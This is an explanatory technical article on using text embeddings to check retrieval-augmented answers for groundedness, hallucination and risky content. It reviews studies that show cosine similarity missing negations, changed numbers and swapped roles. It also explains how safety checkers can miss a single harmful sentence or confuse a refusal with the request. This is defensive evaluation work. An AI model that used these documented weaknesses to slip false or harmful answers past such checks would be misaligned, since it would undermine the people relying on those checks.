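None of these formulas can separate a2 from a true sentence about withdrawals, because the encoder processes c2 and a2 separately. An entailment model takes in both texts together and predicts whether the second follows from the first, so it has a better chance of detecting the contradiction. Sudjianto and colleagues include one as an alternative way to measure groundedness. For each answer sentence:

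1. The model takes in the whole context together with the sentence and produces one embedding x for the combination.
2. A linear classifier computes a number called a logit, z = w · x + b, where training has fixed the vector w and the number b.
3. Dividing by the length of w gives D = z / ‖w‖. This is the distance from x to the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where z = 0.
4. The sigmoid function turns D into a score between 0 and 1: σ(D) = 1 / (1 + e^−D).

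A positive D suggests that the context entails the sentence, and a negative D marks the sentence as a possible hallucination. Because the model receives the whole context, it can in principle combine information from several context sentences, which taking the highest cosine similarity cannot do.

HCAT divides the classifier's logit z by ‖w‖ before applying the sigmoid, so its score looks like a probability but isn't the one the classifier learned. When a classifier has a single logit, training normally fits σ(z), the sigmoid of the undivided logit, to the labels. If z = 4, the classifier's probability of entailment is σ(4), or 0.98. With ‖w‖ = 4, the distance is 1 and HCAT's score is only 0.73. With ‖w‖ = 0.5, the distance is 8 and the score is over 0.999. Because ‖w‖ depends on the model and not on the two texts, two entailment models that assign a sentence the same probability can give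 it different HCAT scores.

Dividing by ‖w‖ does limited harm in practice. Within one model ‖w‖ is a fixed positive number, so the division preserves the order of the sentences and therefore the AUC. A score above 0.5 still corresponds to a probability above 0.5. Fitting the scores to human verdicts afterwards can also correct the scale. Without that correction, a score of 0.73 does not mean a 73% chance of support.

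A more serious problem arises with the usual kind of entailment model, which has three logits, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. If the logits are 1, 3 and −2, the model gives entailment a probability of 12% and neutral 88%, but a rule based only on whether the entailment logit is positive would count the sentence as grounded. Adding 10 to all three logits would make them all positive without changing any probability. With such a model it is safer to use the entailment probability directly.

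### One embedding for a long text

At the other extreme from BERTScore, an evaluator can embed the whole answer as a single vector and compare it with large pieces of the source. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for paper summaries in AI-written peer reviews. Each paper is split into 512-token chunks, with 128 tokens of overlap between neighbours, and every chunk is embedded. The score is the sum of the summary's five highest cosine similarities with the chunks, so it can be at most 5.

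Summaries by human experts scored 4.21 on average. Of the 15 AI systems, 14 scored higher, including GPT-5.2 at 4.46 and DeepReviewer-14B, a model trained to write reviews, at 4.66. Li and colleagues explain that people write short, abstract summaries, while models list details and repeat specific terms from the paper, which brings their embeddings closer to the chunks. They don't conclude that the models summarise better. An evaluator who used this score to choose between systems would favour the wordier ones.

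Li and colleagues nevertheless treat the score as a proxy for detecting hallucinations. In support, they report that systems with higher summary scores also predicted human ratings of the papers more accurately, but the evidence for this is mixed. Among the six open models, Qwen3-30B had the highest summary score but only the fourth-smallest rating error. Even a perfect relation between summary score and rating error would not show that the score drops when a summary contains a false statement. A summary with one wrong number would have almost the same vector as the correct summary.

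The score is also a weak measure of coverage, although Li and colleagues say it measures coverage. It ignores everything outside the five closest chunks, so a summary only about the experiments could score well if five chunks describe experiments. HCAT's completeness score has the opposite fault because it counts every sentence of the context. A checker with a list of the paper's main points could avoid both problems, but someone would have to write the list.

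### Comparing several answers to the same question

The remaining scores for single questions don't use the documents. Like SelfCheckGPT, they measure only how consistent a model's answers are, so a model that misreads c2 the same way every time will pass.

*CHECKEMBED* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, which asks a model the same question k times, embeds each full reply as one vector, and computes the cosine for every pair of replies. Ten replies give 45 cosines. A high average with little spread indicates a stable answer. Besta and colleagues suggest an average above 0.9 and a standard deviation below 0.05 as signs of good quality, although their own showcase example, at 0.95 and 0.06, narrowly misses the second threshold. These figures are best taken as rough guides because typical cosines vary so much between encoders.

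CheckEmbed was tested on 238 generated passages based on Wikipedia biographies, in which people had labelled every sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or seriously inaccurate. With the best encoders, the Spearman correlation between CheckEmbed's scores and the passages' accuracy was 76.2, on a scale where 100 is perfect. It was 73.8 for a version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an entailment model, and 67.9 for BERTScore. On Pearson correlation, which also takes the size of the differences into account, the SelfCheckGPT version was slightly ahead (74.1 against 73.6). CheckEmbed and this version of SelfCheckGPT were therefore about equally accurate, but CheckEmbed's comparisons ran more than 30 times faster. CheckEmbed's accuracy improved little beyond six to eight replies.

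Small errors are harder to detect. Besta and colleagues had a model summarise legal articles and deliberately insert between one and ten factual mistakes. CheckEmbed's scores were clearly lower only when there were more than five mistakes. On descriptions of scientific topics, a single mistake was enough to lower the scores clearly, so sensitivity seems to depend heavily on the kind of text. The legal result is more worrying because a bank's assistant is more likely to get one figure wrong than six.

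Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, replace the average cosine with a measure that can tell whether answers fall into groups. They modify an earlier method, Kernel Language Entropy, which runs an entailment model on every pair of answers. EGKE uses embeddings instead:

1. Sample ten answers, put the question in front of each one, and embed them. The question helps because an answer like "1968" means little alone.
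2. Give each pair of answers a weight w = exp(−‖ei − ej‖² / 2σ²), where ei and ej are the embeddings and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Identical embeddings get a weight of 1.
3. Put the weights in a matrix W, and form L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of W.
4. Compute K = e^(−tL) with t = 0.3. This describes how heat would spread in a network whose links have these weights, so each entry of K is large if heat flows easily between the two answers.
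5. Rescale K so that every diagonal entry is 1/10, find its eigenvalues λ, and compute the entropy −Σ λ log λ.

High entropy means the answers disagree. With these settings and natural logarithms, the entropy is about 1.30 if all ten embeddings are identical, 2.04 if they form two unrelated groups of five, and 2.30 if no two are alike.

Sankalpana and colleagues tried values of σ from 0.1 to 0.7, and 0.1 worked best. This value makes the method so strict that only near-identical answers count as agreeing. For embeddings of length 1, the weight is exp(−100 × (1 − cosine)), so a pair with a cosine of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.37 and a pair with 0.95 gets less than 0.01. Since 0.1 was the smallest value they tried, a smaller one might do better.

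Sankalpana and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 on five sets of questions, using the entropy from EGKE to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The average AUC over the 30 combinations was 0.793, the highest of the methods compared. Averaging their figures gives 0.766 for Kernel Language Entropy and 0.792 for semantic entropy, which uses an entailment model to group answers with the same meaning. EGKE therefore performs about as well as the best entailment-based method without running an entailment model on every pair of answers. Its lead over Kernel Language Entropy is less certain, because the researchers chose σ on the same questions they used for testing. With σ = 0.2, EGKE's average falls to 0.769, only 0.003 above Kernel Language Entropy.

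The results by dataset are more informative for RAG systems. In four of the five datasets, the models had to answer without the passage that normally accompanies the question, which makes them less certain and gives the method more disagreement to detect. EGKE beat Kernel Language Entropy in all 24 comparisons on these datasets. In the fifth, a set of short arithmetic problems, the models did get the accompanying text, and EGKE tied one of the six comparisons and lost the other five. The arithmetic may explain this, since answers that differ only in a number can have very similar embeddings. The labels recorded whether answers matched the known correct ones, so even the good results concern factual accuracy, not faithfulness to documents.

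### Comparing whole collections of text

MAUVE measures how closely a large batch of machine-written text resembles a batch of human-written text. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) developed it for tasks such as continuing a story, which have no single right answer. They embed thousands of texts of both kinds, sort the embeddings into 500 clusters, and calculate the share of each batch that falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P for the human texts and Q for the machine texts.

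The two histograms can differ in two ways. The machine may produce text that people rarely write, or fail to produce text that they often write. MAUVE measures both against mixtures of the histograms, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1. The gap between Q and R reflects the first kind of error and the gap between P and R the second. Each gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example

KL(P‖R) = Σj P(j) log [P(j) / R(j)]

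where j runs over the clusters. Every λ gives one point with coordinates exp(−5 KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−5 KL(P‖R)), and MAUVE is the area under the curve that these points trace. It is 1 if the histograms are identical and approaches 0 as they separate.

Text from GPT-2 had a MAUVE score of 0.02 when the model always chose the most likely next token, which makes it repeat itself. The score was 0.88 when the model sampled from all tokens and 0.94 when it sampled only from the more likely ones. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of which text seemed more human.

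A bank could use MAUVE to detect whether its assistant's answers had drifted away from those of its staff, but not to check any particular answer, because the score depends only on how many texts fall into each cluster. If "Withdrawing cash abroad is free" and "Withdrawing cash abroad costs 2%" fall into the same cluster, replacing every correct answer with the false one would not change the score.

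## Why a false sentence can score as well supported

The sentences c2 ("Cash withdrawals abroad cost 2% of the amount") and a2 ("Withdrawing cash abroad is free") differ only in the price they state. They share a subject, a situation and some vocabulary, and an encoder learns to represent mostly these features.

The contrastive loss explains why. If the true partner of c2 is a question about withdrawing cash in Spain and the wrong candidates are about other subjects, the encoder can identify the partner by subject alone. It needs to encode the 2% figure only if some hard negatives differ from c2 in price, and such negatives are rare unless a developer adds them deliberately.

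Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, therefore predicts that two answers with the same vocabulary, names and sentence structure should have similar embeddings whether or not they are true. If a question asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" should be about as close to the question as "Canberra". Marín calls this a working hypothesis and has no general proof. A general proof seems unlikely, since an encoder trained on enough contradictions could learn to separate such answers.

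### How little one word changes a vector

Averaging token embeddings makes the problem worse. Suppose for simplicity that all token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Two sentences of n tokens that differ in one token then have a cosine of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.80 for five tokens and 0.98 for 44. Adding k new tokens to a sentence of n tokens gives a cosine of √(n/(n + k)) with the original. But real encoders adjust each token's vector based on its neighbours, so a single "not" could in principle change the whole average.

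In practice, negating a sentence often changes its embedding little. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. With the SONAR encoder, changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, higher than the harmless rewording. If the negation added only the word "not", the formula above predicts the same order, with 0.99 for the negation and 0.98 for the rewording, which added two words. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the number of changed words can matter more than their meaning.

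A fair test of whether an encoder registers negation has to change the same number of tokens each time. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) describes a test that inserts either "not" or a meaningless token at the same place in a sentence. If "not" moves the vector no further than the meaningless token does, the encoder is responding to the insertion rather than the negation.

### Negation and hedging

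*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared negations with paraphrases. In one example, people rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" almost equivalent to the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of nine encoders still gave the headline a higher cosine similarity with its plain negation than with this paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

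Cao then repeated the comparison on a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Among pairs rated 0.8 or higher, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in about 23% of cases. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, the figure was 52%. In all these cases, a similarity threshold low enough to accept the partner also accepts the negation.

Vectors taken from large language models have a similar weakness. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared models such as LLaMA 2 with older encoders on sentences in which they had replaced a word with its opposite or inserted a negation. In both groups, the vectors moved less than the change in meaning warranted. The researchers suspect that the many words the sentences share outweigh the one that differs.

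Hedges, words that weaken a claim without denying it, cause a similar problem. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared three sentences with "Global warming is real", first using the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and then a version they had retrained:

| | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Flat denial, calling it a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
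| Hedged doubt, citing a lack of evidence | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Emphatic agreement, ruling out any doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The original encoder put the flat denial above the emphatic agreement. The retrained one has the order right.

### What retraining repairs, and what it costs

Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negations and two hedged versions for each of 31,000 sentences, then trained the encoder to move the hedged versions closer to the original and the negated ones away. They tested it on NevIR, a benchmark in which each item has two documents and two queries that differ in a negation. The encoder must rank the documents correctly for both queries. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. An encoder that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both queries, so it never succeeds. The original encoder succeeded on 8.1% of items and the retrained one on 40.6%.

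The retrained encoder got worse at some other tasks. Its score fell from 43.1 to 35.8 for general search and from 43.7 to 36.9 for grouping texts by topic. Its classification score improved, and its average over 56 datasets fell by less than two points. A bank that used the retrained encoder to fetch passages might therefore get worse passages. It could use one encoder for search and another for checking, but it would have to store two sets of embeddings.

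A less obvious problem is that training pulls hedged sentences towards unhedged ones, such as "I will probably go to school" towards "I will go to school". If a document says a fee will *probably* be waived and the answer says it *will* be waived, the answer claims more than the document supports, but this training leads the encoder to place the two sentences closer together.

Cao's repair leaves the encoder alone and changes how much each coordinate of its vectors counts. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so one can measure each coordinate's contribution separately:

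1. Collect texts that each have a paraphrase and a negation.
2. For coordinate k, subtract its contribution to the cosine with the negation from its contribution to the cosine with the paraphrase. Average this over all the texts, and divide by the largest average of any coordinate, to get v_k.
3. Give the coordinate the weight w_k = exp(a·v_k) / Σj exp(a·v_j), where a controls how strongly the weights differ.

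On eight recent encoders, the weights raised the share of cases where the paraphrase scored higher than the negation from 77% to 82%. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 86.6 to 85.7. On a harder test with three candidates that mix negations and opposites, accuracy rose from 59% to 75% with 1,000 training examples from that test (guessing gives 33%). The weights also helped gte-Qwen2-7B, an encoder built on a large language model, which went from 82% to 87%. So the vectors contain some information about negation, but plain cosine gives it too little weight.

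Newer encoders still have the problem. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) measures how many relevant facts a search covers in its top 20 results, before and after adding documents that a language model has rewritten to deny some of those facts. Averaged over six collections, a ranking score that rewards covering new facts fell by 0.14 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 0.15 for a recent Jina encoder. It fell by 0.08 for BM25, a decades-old method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The gap was smaller for the share of facts covered, which fell by 0.18 for both encoders and 0.15 for BM25.

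### Numbers, names and roles

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether encoders can distinguish numbers, using 1,000 financial questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. An encoder passes if the correct answer has the higher cosine similarity with the question. Thirteen encoders passed 54% of the time on average across 18 ways of writing the numbers, compared with 50% for guessing.

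Accuracy depended heavily on the number format. Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 70% on single digits with a percent sign but only 52% on four-digit integers, where the average encoder did no better than guessing. The test is also harder than many faithfulness checks because the encoder has to place a number above or below a limit. Comparing c2 with an answer that gives the charge as 3% would only require detecting that the figures differ. Even so, an encoder that gets three in ten percentages wrong gives a bank little reason to rely on it.

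The evidence on names is more favourable. *What is in a name?* (2025) tested encoders on summaries of book plots and found that replacing only the characters' names significantly lowered cosine similarity for every model. This is useful for a faithfulness check, which should detect when an answer is about the wrong person. But a plot summary probably repeats its characters' names several times, while an answer may contain a single name only once, so a wrong name may lower the answer's similarity less.

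Some errors change a sentence's meaning without changing its words. *Sentence Smith* (2025) describes generating test sentences by editing a graph of a sentence's meaning. One edit swaps two roles, so that a snake biting a tiger becomes a tiger biting a snake. An encoder that averaged a fixed vector for each word would give both sentences the same embedding. Encoders that take word order into account can distinguish them, but the two sentences still share every word.

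In all these cases the false detail moves the vector, but a threshold is useful only if the detail moves it further than ordinary rewording does. Scores of supported sentences vary because some repeat the document's wording and others don't. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. If a false detail lowers the average score by 0.02 without changing the spread, the AUC is 0.57, compared with over 0.99 for a change of subject that lowers it by 0.30.

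### The Semantic Illusion

Tests on edited sentences don't show how often a checker would go wrong on whole answers. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, published in December 2025, measured this on four datasets with three scores, each of which is higher for more suspicious answers:

- **Embedding score:** 1 minus the highest cosine between the whole answer and any retrieved document.
- **Entailment score:** an entailment model gives each sentence its highest probability of following from any document. The score is 1 minus the lowest of these probabilities.
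- **Token score:** the share of the answer's content words that have no match in the documents with a similarity of at least 0.3.

The main results use the average of the three. Sinha used a statistical method called conformal prediction to set the threshold from examples of hallucinations, so that the check would catch about 95% of them.

| Dataset | Source of the false answers | Sample size | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
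|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions on similar topics | 595 | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 629 | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral | 300 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 biographies | 238 | 96.5% | 50% |

A check that flagged 95% of answers at random would catch 95% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 95% of the good answers. Compared with random flagging, the false alarm rate is about seven points lower on RAGTruth and slightly higher on HaluEval. The RAGTruth rate comes from only 65 faithful answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 94.5%, which barely excludes the 95% expected from guessing.

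The swapped answers were easy to catch. They scored 0.49 on average, against 0.11 for the correct ones, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. An evaluator who tested a checker only on answers like these would think it nearly perfect.

Sinha then tried other methods on HaluEval. Each score failed on its own, with false alarm rates of 100% for embeddings, 100% for entailment and 98% for tokens. A larger encoder from OpenAI, text-embedding-3-large, also had a rate of 100%. A reranker, which processes the document and the answer together to judge relevance, had 99%, and a method based on the attention patterns inside a language model had 100%. A combination of two entailment models had a much lower rate of 57%.

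GPT-4o-mini had the lowest false alarm rate. Sinha gave it the document and the answer and asked for a one-word verdict. It wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers (confidence interval 3% to 14%) but caught only 67% of the hallucinations, so comparing it with methods set to catch 95% is unfair. When Sinha raised the threshold so that the similarity scores also caught only 67%, they still wrongly flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. Flagging 67% of all answers at random would do better and would wrongly flag about 67% of the faithful ones. The appendix gives GPT-4o-mini's false alarm rate as 11% without explaining the difference, but this would hardly change the comparison.

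### Weak points in the study

Hallucinations scored higher on average than faithful texts on both WikiBio (0.162 to 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 to 0.302). This contradicts Sinha's report that they scored higher on WikiBio but lower on HaluEval. The gap is wider on WikiBio, which fits Sinha's view that GPT-3 invented facts more crudely than ChatGPT did.

Other figures are also hard to reconcile. If the HaluEval scores followed bell curves with the averages and spreads that Sinha gives, the AUC would be about 0.56 and the curves would overlap by roughly 90%. Sinha reports an overlap of 28% but doesn't define the term. WikiBio's reported overlap is larger, at 68%, yet its false alarm rate is half of HaluEval's.

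The WikiBio result is weak evidence. About 92% of the dataset's 238 texts contain hallucinations, so only about 19 are faithful. With so few, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 70%.

Sinha concludes from the HaluEval tests that all methods based on semantic similarity fail for the same reason. The entailment combination is evidence against this, because its false alarm rate was 57% at a detection rate of 93%, which is poor but far better than guessing. *RAGognizer* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, reports that a standard entailment model had an AUC of 0.78 on HaluEval's question-answering data and 0.53 on RAGTruth's. MiniCheck-7B, a model trained for fact-checking, had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.63. The performance of entailment models therefore varies a lot between datasets, and on HaluEval they rank answers fairly well.

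A detector can have a decent AUC and still have a very high false alarm rate at 95% detection. Suppose one hallucination in ten scores as better supported than any faithful answer, and the other nine score worse than all of them. The AUC is 0.90, but any threshold that catches 95% of the hallucinations also flags every faithful answer. This may explain part of Sinha's result, but it can't explain all of it, because a threshold that catches 67% of the hallucinations in this example would give no false alarms, while Sinha found a 78% false alarm rate at that detection level.

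HaluEval's false answers may differ from unintentional mistakes. Sinha calls them "real" hallucinations, in contrast to the swapped answers, but Marín points out that ChatGPT wrote them on request. Marín also found that the plain cosine between question and answer, which ignores the documents, separated HaluEval's correct and false answers with an AUC of 0.94. A figure that high suggests that something other than lack of support distinguishes the false answers.

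Marín also tried a score that does use the documents, the angle between answer and question divided by the angle between answer and context. A value above 1 means the answer is closer to the context than to the question. The ratio averaged 1.18 for HaluEval's correct answers and 0.91 for the false ones, with an AUC of 0.81 over five encoders. So the embeddings contained usable information on a dataset where Sinha's score had none. The ratio is designed to catch answers that echo the question and ignore the documents. It would probably miss a2, which is close to c2.

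### Tests from 2026

The language models behind Sinha's datasets date from 2023 or earlier, and current models make fewer and subtler mistakes. Marín's dataset, which is somewhat closer to present conditions, has 212 questions from fields such as medicine, finance and programming, each with a verified answer and two false ones. A person without expertise wrote one false answer from memory, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was instructed to write the other. For each question, Marín checked whether the correct answer had a higher cosine with the question than a false one did, which would happen half the time by chance.

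| False answers | Correct answer closer to the question | Similarity of correct and false answer |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |
| Human, from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |

The ranges cover four encoders. On the two harder sets, cosine similarity did better than guessing but got about one pair in four wrong. An entailment model that was also given only the question and the answer did worse, scoring 57.5% on the human answers.

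The rate varied widely by subject. It was 57% where answers follow a fixed template, as in explanations of programming commands, and 88% for general explanations of how things work. One false answer had the same form as a correct explanation but said that the SQL command GROUP BY splits a query across machines. In a general explanation, a person who doesn't know how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works may describe protein folding instead, which uses different vocabulary. Marín expects errors about financial rules to be hard to detect because a false account of a pension plan uses the same terms as a true one.

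A false answer can even score higher on similarity than a true one. TruthfulQA pairs each of 817 questions with a true answer and a popular misconception. Cosine similarity to the question had an AUC of 0.37 for identifying the true answer, so the misconception was usually closer. This may be partly because the true answers in this dataset tend to be longer and more hedged. The entailment model did worse, with an AUC of 0.31. These tests measure factual accuracy without any documents, and a single person wrote the human answers, so they give only a rough idea of how a RAG checker would perform.

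In April 2026, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues also reported AUCs below 0.5, in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. They tested cosine scores on 5,000 answers Llama 2 7B gave to questions about Wikipedia passages. A second language model, Mistral 7B, had labelled the answers as supported or not. Three ways of combining the cosines each gave an AUC of about 0.41, and counting shared words gave 0.42. A classifier trained on the Llama model's internal activations reached 0.86.

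The cosines were of little use in this test, but the AUC of 0.41 doesn't establish that similarity to the documents is worse than guessing. The scores appear to compare each answer with the known correct answers, not the passage. Salehmohamed and colleagues also don't state whether a high score indicates support or hallucination. If they scored it the wrong way round, the true AUC is 0.59. Some of the questions also have no answer in the passage, so the right response is to decline. A proper refusal has no correct answer to resemble, so these refusals could easily lower the AUC.

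New studies often still rely on answers from old models. For example, Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scored 4,191 sentences from RAGTruth, 534 of them unsupported. The method measures how much less probable a language model finds a sentence once the documents are removed, and the drop should be large if the sentence rests on them. Without any training, the method reached an AUC between 0.72 and 0.75 with six models. Bouke did not test embeddings, but the result shows that RAGTruth's errors can be detected with fairly little computation, so poor labels can't be the whole reason why similarity scores do badly there.

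### Where similarity does well

Cosine similarity has also had some respectable results. In SHROOM, a 2024 SemEval competition, teams had to find hallucinations in machine translations, paraphrases and dictionary-style definitions. Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2024), in *IRIT-Berger-Levrault at SemEval-2024*, compared each output with a reference text and flagged it if the cosine was below a threshold. With their best encoder, this method was right 78% of the time in both parts of the competition. It ranked 22nd of 48 entries in one part, where the winner reached 85%, and 22nd of 45 in the other, where the winner reached 81%. It beat their attempts to use Llama 2 and Mistral as judges, which were right between 52% and 68% of the time. Those models were small by today's standards, so the result has no bearing on current judges.

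Bendahman and colleagues credit the short texts, which were one or two sentences long and seldom contained names. In one example, the reference is "I polished up the floor and furniture" and the output is "I've got the floor and the furniture". The wrong verb is one of only three content words, so it affects the vector much more than one wrong word in a 44-word sentence would. The team also had about 1,000 labelled examples for choosing the thresholds, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.90 depending on the encoder.

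The reference texts probably also helped. A good translation should mean the same as its reference, so any real difference in meaning is a fault. A RAG system's answer should say only a small part of what its documents say, in words that suit the question, so even a faithful answer may be some distance from every passage. Sankalpana and colleagues compared repeated answers with each other and got an average AUC of 0.79. This resembles the translation case, because answers to the same question should agree.

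The size of the error matters even more. Similarity did well on swapped answers and on HaluEval's question-answer pairs, where true and false answers had clearly different embeddings. It did worse on Marín's harder sets, where the false answers stayed close to the true ones. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of hallucination research, describes embedding-based detection as robust in capturing semantic discrepancies, though weaker in unfamiliar domains and in languages with little training data. The evidence supports the claim of robustness for differences in subject, but not for a changed price, a missing "not" or two swapped roles.

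A bank can test whether such a score detects false details before relying on it. It can take a few hundred correct answers, write two versions of each, one reworded with the same meaning and one with a single false detail, and measure how much each version's similarity to the documents drops from the original's. If the drop isn't clearly larger for the false versions, no threshold will separate them from the reworded ones.

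## How embeddings are used to find risky content

A faithful answer can still do harm. If a bank's document collection includes a customer's home address, an answer that reveals it to a stranger has full support from the documents. A bank therefore has to check for risky content separately, and there are at least four kinds to look for:

| Risk | Example | Evidence a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
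| Toxicity | The assistant insults a customer who is overdrawn | The wording of the answer |
| Unfair treatment | Women get less helpful answers about loans than men do | Answers to questions that differ only in the customer's sex |
| Disclosure of private data | The answer contains another customer's address | Whose address it is and who may see it |
| Help with harmful acts | The answer explains how to open an account in someone else's name | Whether the answer gives usable help |

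Embeddings suit some of these risks better than others. Comparing an answer with known examples could reveal an insult or harmful instructions, because these appear in the answer itself. Unfair treatment may not be visible in any single answer. An encoder also can't distinguish a bank's help desk number from a customer's by the number alone.

The checker also needs a threshold for how harmful text must be before it is flagged. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 before training a language model on them. Mild profanity scores 1, while hate speech and disclosing personal data without consent score 5. Mild financial advice without professional endorsement scores 2, so a bank that adopted this scale unchanged might flag much of its assistant's ordinary work.

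### Why an average hides one bad sentence

Faithfulness requires support for each statement, whereas a text is safe only if no part of it contains risky content. One insult in a ten-sentence text is therefore a safety problem even if the other nine sentences are polite.

Suppose a checker gives each sentence of a ten-sentence answer a risk similarity, meaning its closeness to known harmful texts. One sentence scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0.1. Then

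mean = (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.18

maximum = 0.9

With a threshold of 0.5, only the maximum sentence score flags the answer. Ten harmless sentences scoring 0.2 each would have a higher mean than this answer. Embedding the whole answer as one vector also tends to dilute the bad sentence, because it contributes only a small share of the tokens.

Like the minimum groundedness score, the maximum score causes more false alarms as answers get longer. A compromise is to average scores over short stretches of text and take the highest average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averages over neighbouring tokens so that one stray high score can't flag a whole text. With stretches of three sentences, the example scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.37. This is twice the plain mean but still below the threshold, so the method is probably better at detecting instructions that run over several sentences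 than at detecting a single insult.

### Similarity to a bank of harmful examples

The simplest risk score takes a collection of harmful examples h1 to hm and finds the closest one:

risk(x) = the highest of cos(x, h1), …, cos(x, hm)

The checker sets an answer's risk to the highest risk of any of its sentences. The formula is the same as for groundedness, except that harmful examples replace the context and the maximum replaces the mean.

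With embedding-based retrieval, covering a new kind of harm requires only new examples, with no retraining. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for TikTok to catch new trends in inappropriate videos. In a test on 25 trends, with 5% of each trend's videos used as examples, the AUC was 0.996 with an encoder that processes both images and text, 0.96 with images alone, and 0.85 for a conventional classifier. On three live trends, the system found over 95% of the videos and the classifier found under 3%. The classifier had no examples of these trends, so the comparison shows the value of fresh examples more than any advantage of cosine similarity.

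The results may not carry over to chatbot answers. Videos in one trend tend to resemble each other, and Liang and colleagues describe trends as dense clusters, but harmful answers can have little in common. Their encoder also learned from 230 million videos with detailed labels, many of them for specific risks. When they trained another encoder on the same data with CLIP, a method that doesn't use these labels, 9% to 56% of the 200 closest videos were correct matches, depending on the task, compared with 69% to 89% for the encoder trained on the labels.

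An ordinary text encoder mostly captures topic, so it may place a warning about a scam close to instructions for carrying it out. It may also place a refusal close to the refused request. "I can't help you open an account in someone else's name" shares most of its words with the request, and negation often changes an embedding very little.

A low score is also hard to interpret, since it only means that the text is unlike the examples. A bank of slurs, for example, does not help detect fraud. *Case as Judge* (2026) moderates content by comparing it with past cases, and lists the accuracy, coverage, balance and freshness of its case library as limits on performance. *RAR* (2025) adds harmful examples to the RAG system's search index, so that the system rejects any question that retrieves one. This method checks only the questions, not the answers.

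### Distance to an average

Instead of comparing a text with every example, a checker can average the embeddings of all the harmful examples into one vector, known as a prototype. With a second prototype for safe examples, the score is

risk(x) = cos(x, μ_harmful) − cos(x, μ_safe)

where μ stands for a prototype. The subtraction helps because harmful and safe texts on the same subjects share much of their embedding, and the shared part largely cancels. Some developers use the safe prototype alone, which spares them from collecting harmful examples but creates problems of its own.

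Averaging works badly when the examples are of different kinds. Suppose insults have the embedding (1, 0) and fraud instructions have (0, 1). Their average, the prototype, is (0.5, 0.5), and its cosine with either is 0.71. A harmless text at (1, 1) has a cosine of 1 with the prototype, so it looks riskier than either. Using a separate prototype for each kind of harm avoids this. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) computes one average per moderation label from posts on the social network Bluesky and uses the posts nearest to each average as typical examples of that label.

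### Training a classifier on embeddings

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples which directions in the embedding space matter. The simplest kind, logistic regression, applies the sigmoid function σ to a linear score, as in the entailment classifier described earlier:

p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

Training chooses w and b so that p is high for the harmful examples and low for the safe ones, and leaves the encoder unchanged. The classifier can give little weight to coordinates that mainly reflect the text's subject, whereas plain cosine similarity uses all coordinates without reweighting them.

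The vectors can also come from inside the language model that writes the answers, which saves running a separate encoder. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a small neural network on the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. On BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with human safety labels, the network's F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 82.7%. Earlier papers reported scores between 84.4% and 89.9% for three dedicated safety models with seven billion parameters. The network comes fairly close with only 12.6 million parameters, so it adds little computation. A bank that rents its language model from a vendor usually has no access to these internal vectors.

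### Tests on prompts

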